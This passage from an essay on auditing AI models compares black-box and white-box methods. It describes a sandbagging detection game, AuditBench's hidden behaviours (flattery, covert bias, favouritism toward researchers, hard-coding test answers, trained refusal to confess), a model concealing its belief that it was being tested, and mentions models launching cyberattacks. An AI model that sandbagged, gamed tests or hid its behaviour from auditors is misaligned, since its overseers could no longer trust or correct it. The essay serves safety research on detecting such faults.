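They classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. In the first phase, they even recommended Cedar as the only model fit for release. Reading transcripts had mostly worked in a trial game with simpler models, but here it misled them. They grew suspicious of Yew because it performed worse than they expected for a model of its apparent size.

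The probes did better than the transcripts, giving clearly raised readings for Cedar on many tests, but the investigators didn't trust the readings enough to act on them. Their doubts were reasonable, because double negatives also triggered the probes and the probe for Oak didn't work. The rules also favoured the probes. They allowed the first team to train its models to fool black-box methods but not white-box ones, so a determined developer could probably make probes less reliable than they were here.

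Fine-tuning on a single correct answer was the most effective method. The idea is that one example can't teach a model much about a subject, so a large improvement suggests that the ability was already there. This method revealed that Cedar was sandbagging. The investigators ran out of time to try it on Oak, but later analysis showed that it would have raised Oak's score on hacking challenges by about 35 percentage points. However, it also raised Baobab's score on hard science questions by 10 points although Baobab wasn't sandbagging, so a higher score doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging.

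Human teams are expensive, and they can't repeat a game once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent investigated 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it, and all were then trained not to confess it. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool. It made ten guesses per run, and a run succeeded if any guess was right.

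| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and raw text for the model to continue, with a helper model writing the text | 58.0% |
| Chat and invented user messages written by the model, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Chat and forced first words of the reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Chat and a steering vector for honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box, although they go beyond what a normal chat window allows. Without the helper, the same tools did no better than chat alone. White-box tools helped only with the models that were easiest to audit, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing. For these models, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by about 4 points.

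One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. No white-box tool helped the agent find this. When the agent made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. White-box tools helped much more with some models that were sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found that behaviour in one run of 16 with chat alone, in eight with features from a sparse autoencoder, and in 14 with a tool that describes activations in words. Two of the black-box tools with a helper each led the agent to it in 15 runs.

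The agent was part of the problem. One model cheated on programming tests by hard-coding the expected answers. The sparse autoencoder pointed to features about the input and output format of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. A more capable agent might make better use of such clues. Steering for honesty often misled the agent by making models admit to faults they didn't have. Steering can create a behaviour as well as reveal it, which is also a reason for caution about results like the 8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

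Newer tools are meant to make activations easier to read. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One turns an activation into a description in words, and the other is trained to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. The training requires only that the second copy can use the description, not that the description is true. Still, during Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and the researchers confirmed their findings by other methods. Agents with this tool also did better than the baselines on a test with a deliberately misaligned model.

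Well-designed black-box tools have so far found more of the behaviours that show up in a model's text than white-box tools have, and they are cheaper to use. White-box tools do better when the evidence does not appear in that text. Lindsey says that Anthropic now needs them to investigate real incidents, including cyberattacks by its own models on outside systems, because these investigations often depend on knowing what drove the model's decisions.

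### Repairing a fault

Goedecke's preference for training holds up fairly well. In the sandbagging game, fine-tuning on one correct answer restored the full ability of both sandbagging models. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend it as a precaution, though it is less reliable for detecting sandbagging. The example has to come from the task in question. Training on other tasks helped Cedar, which underperformed almost everywhere, but would not have fixed a model like Oak. In *WeightBench*, gradient descent also beat every agent's repair of a language model.

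Some faults don't require either. A change of settings may help with Qwen's looping about as much as Astra's edit did, and it takes almost no effort to try.

Direct edits have done best with few training examples, as when the WeightCode programs beat fine-tuning on damaged pictures. They can also change far fewer weights than training does. A small edit is easier to inspect and reverse, though it can still have side effects.

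White-box access is also useful for checking whether training has repaired a model. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training, which suggests that the training had left the harmful abilities in place. Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. The models did worse on questions about it, and those scores alone would have made the repair look complete, but most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Examining individual neurons helped show how they hid it.

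### Gaining scientific knowledge

Black-box experiments can often establish what a model does. If changing the name in a job application, and nothing else in the prompt, changes the model's recommendation, then the name caused the change. Finding out how the name has this effect requires access to the model's internals.

*Reading Made-Up Minds* describes a model that reads that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is really red, and can answer correctly about both Anna's belief and the cup. No one can tell from the outside whether the model stores the two colours in separate places. In the essay's experiments, changing a few directions in the activations switched the answer between belief and reality without altering the stored colours. This suggests that the model keeps the colours in a common form and selects one when it reads the question. Because the directions were trained to have this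 effect, the result needs the same controls as other learned patches.

Amodei sees a similar use in biology. Models can predict patterns in DNA and proteins that people don't understand, but the predictions alone give biologists little insight. Studying how a model makes those predictions might reveal something about the molecules as well as the model.

There is no real alternative to white-box methods for such questions, but the answers take a lot of work and are often incomplete. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. After months of work, researchers identified a group of components involved in one task, but these explained less of the model's behaviour when the format of the questions changed slightly. Nanda's team at DeepMind has since given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now looks for partial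 findings that help with specific safety problems. Similarly, Lindsey says Anthropic's team used to aim for a full understanding of how models work, but now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.
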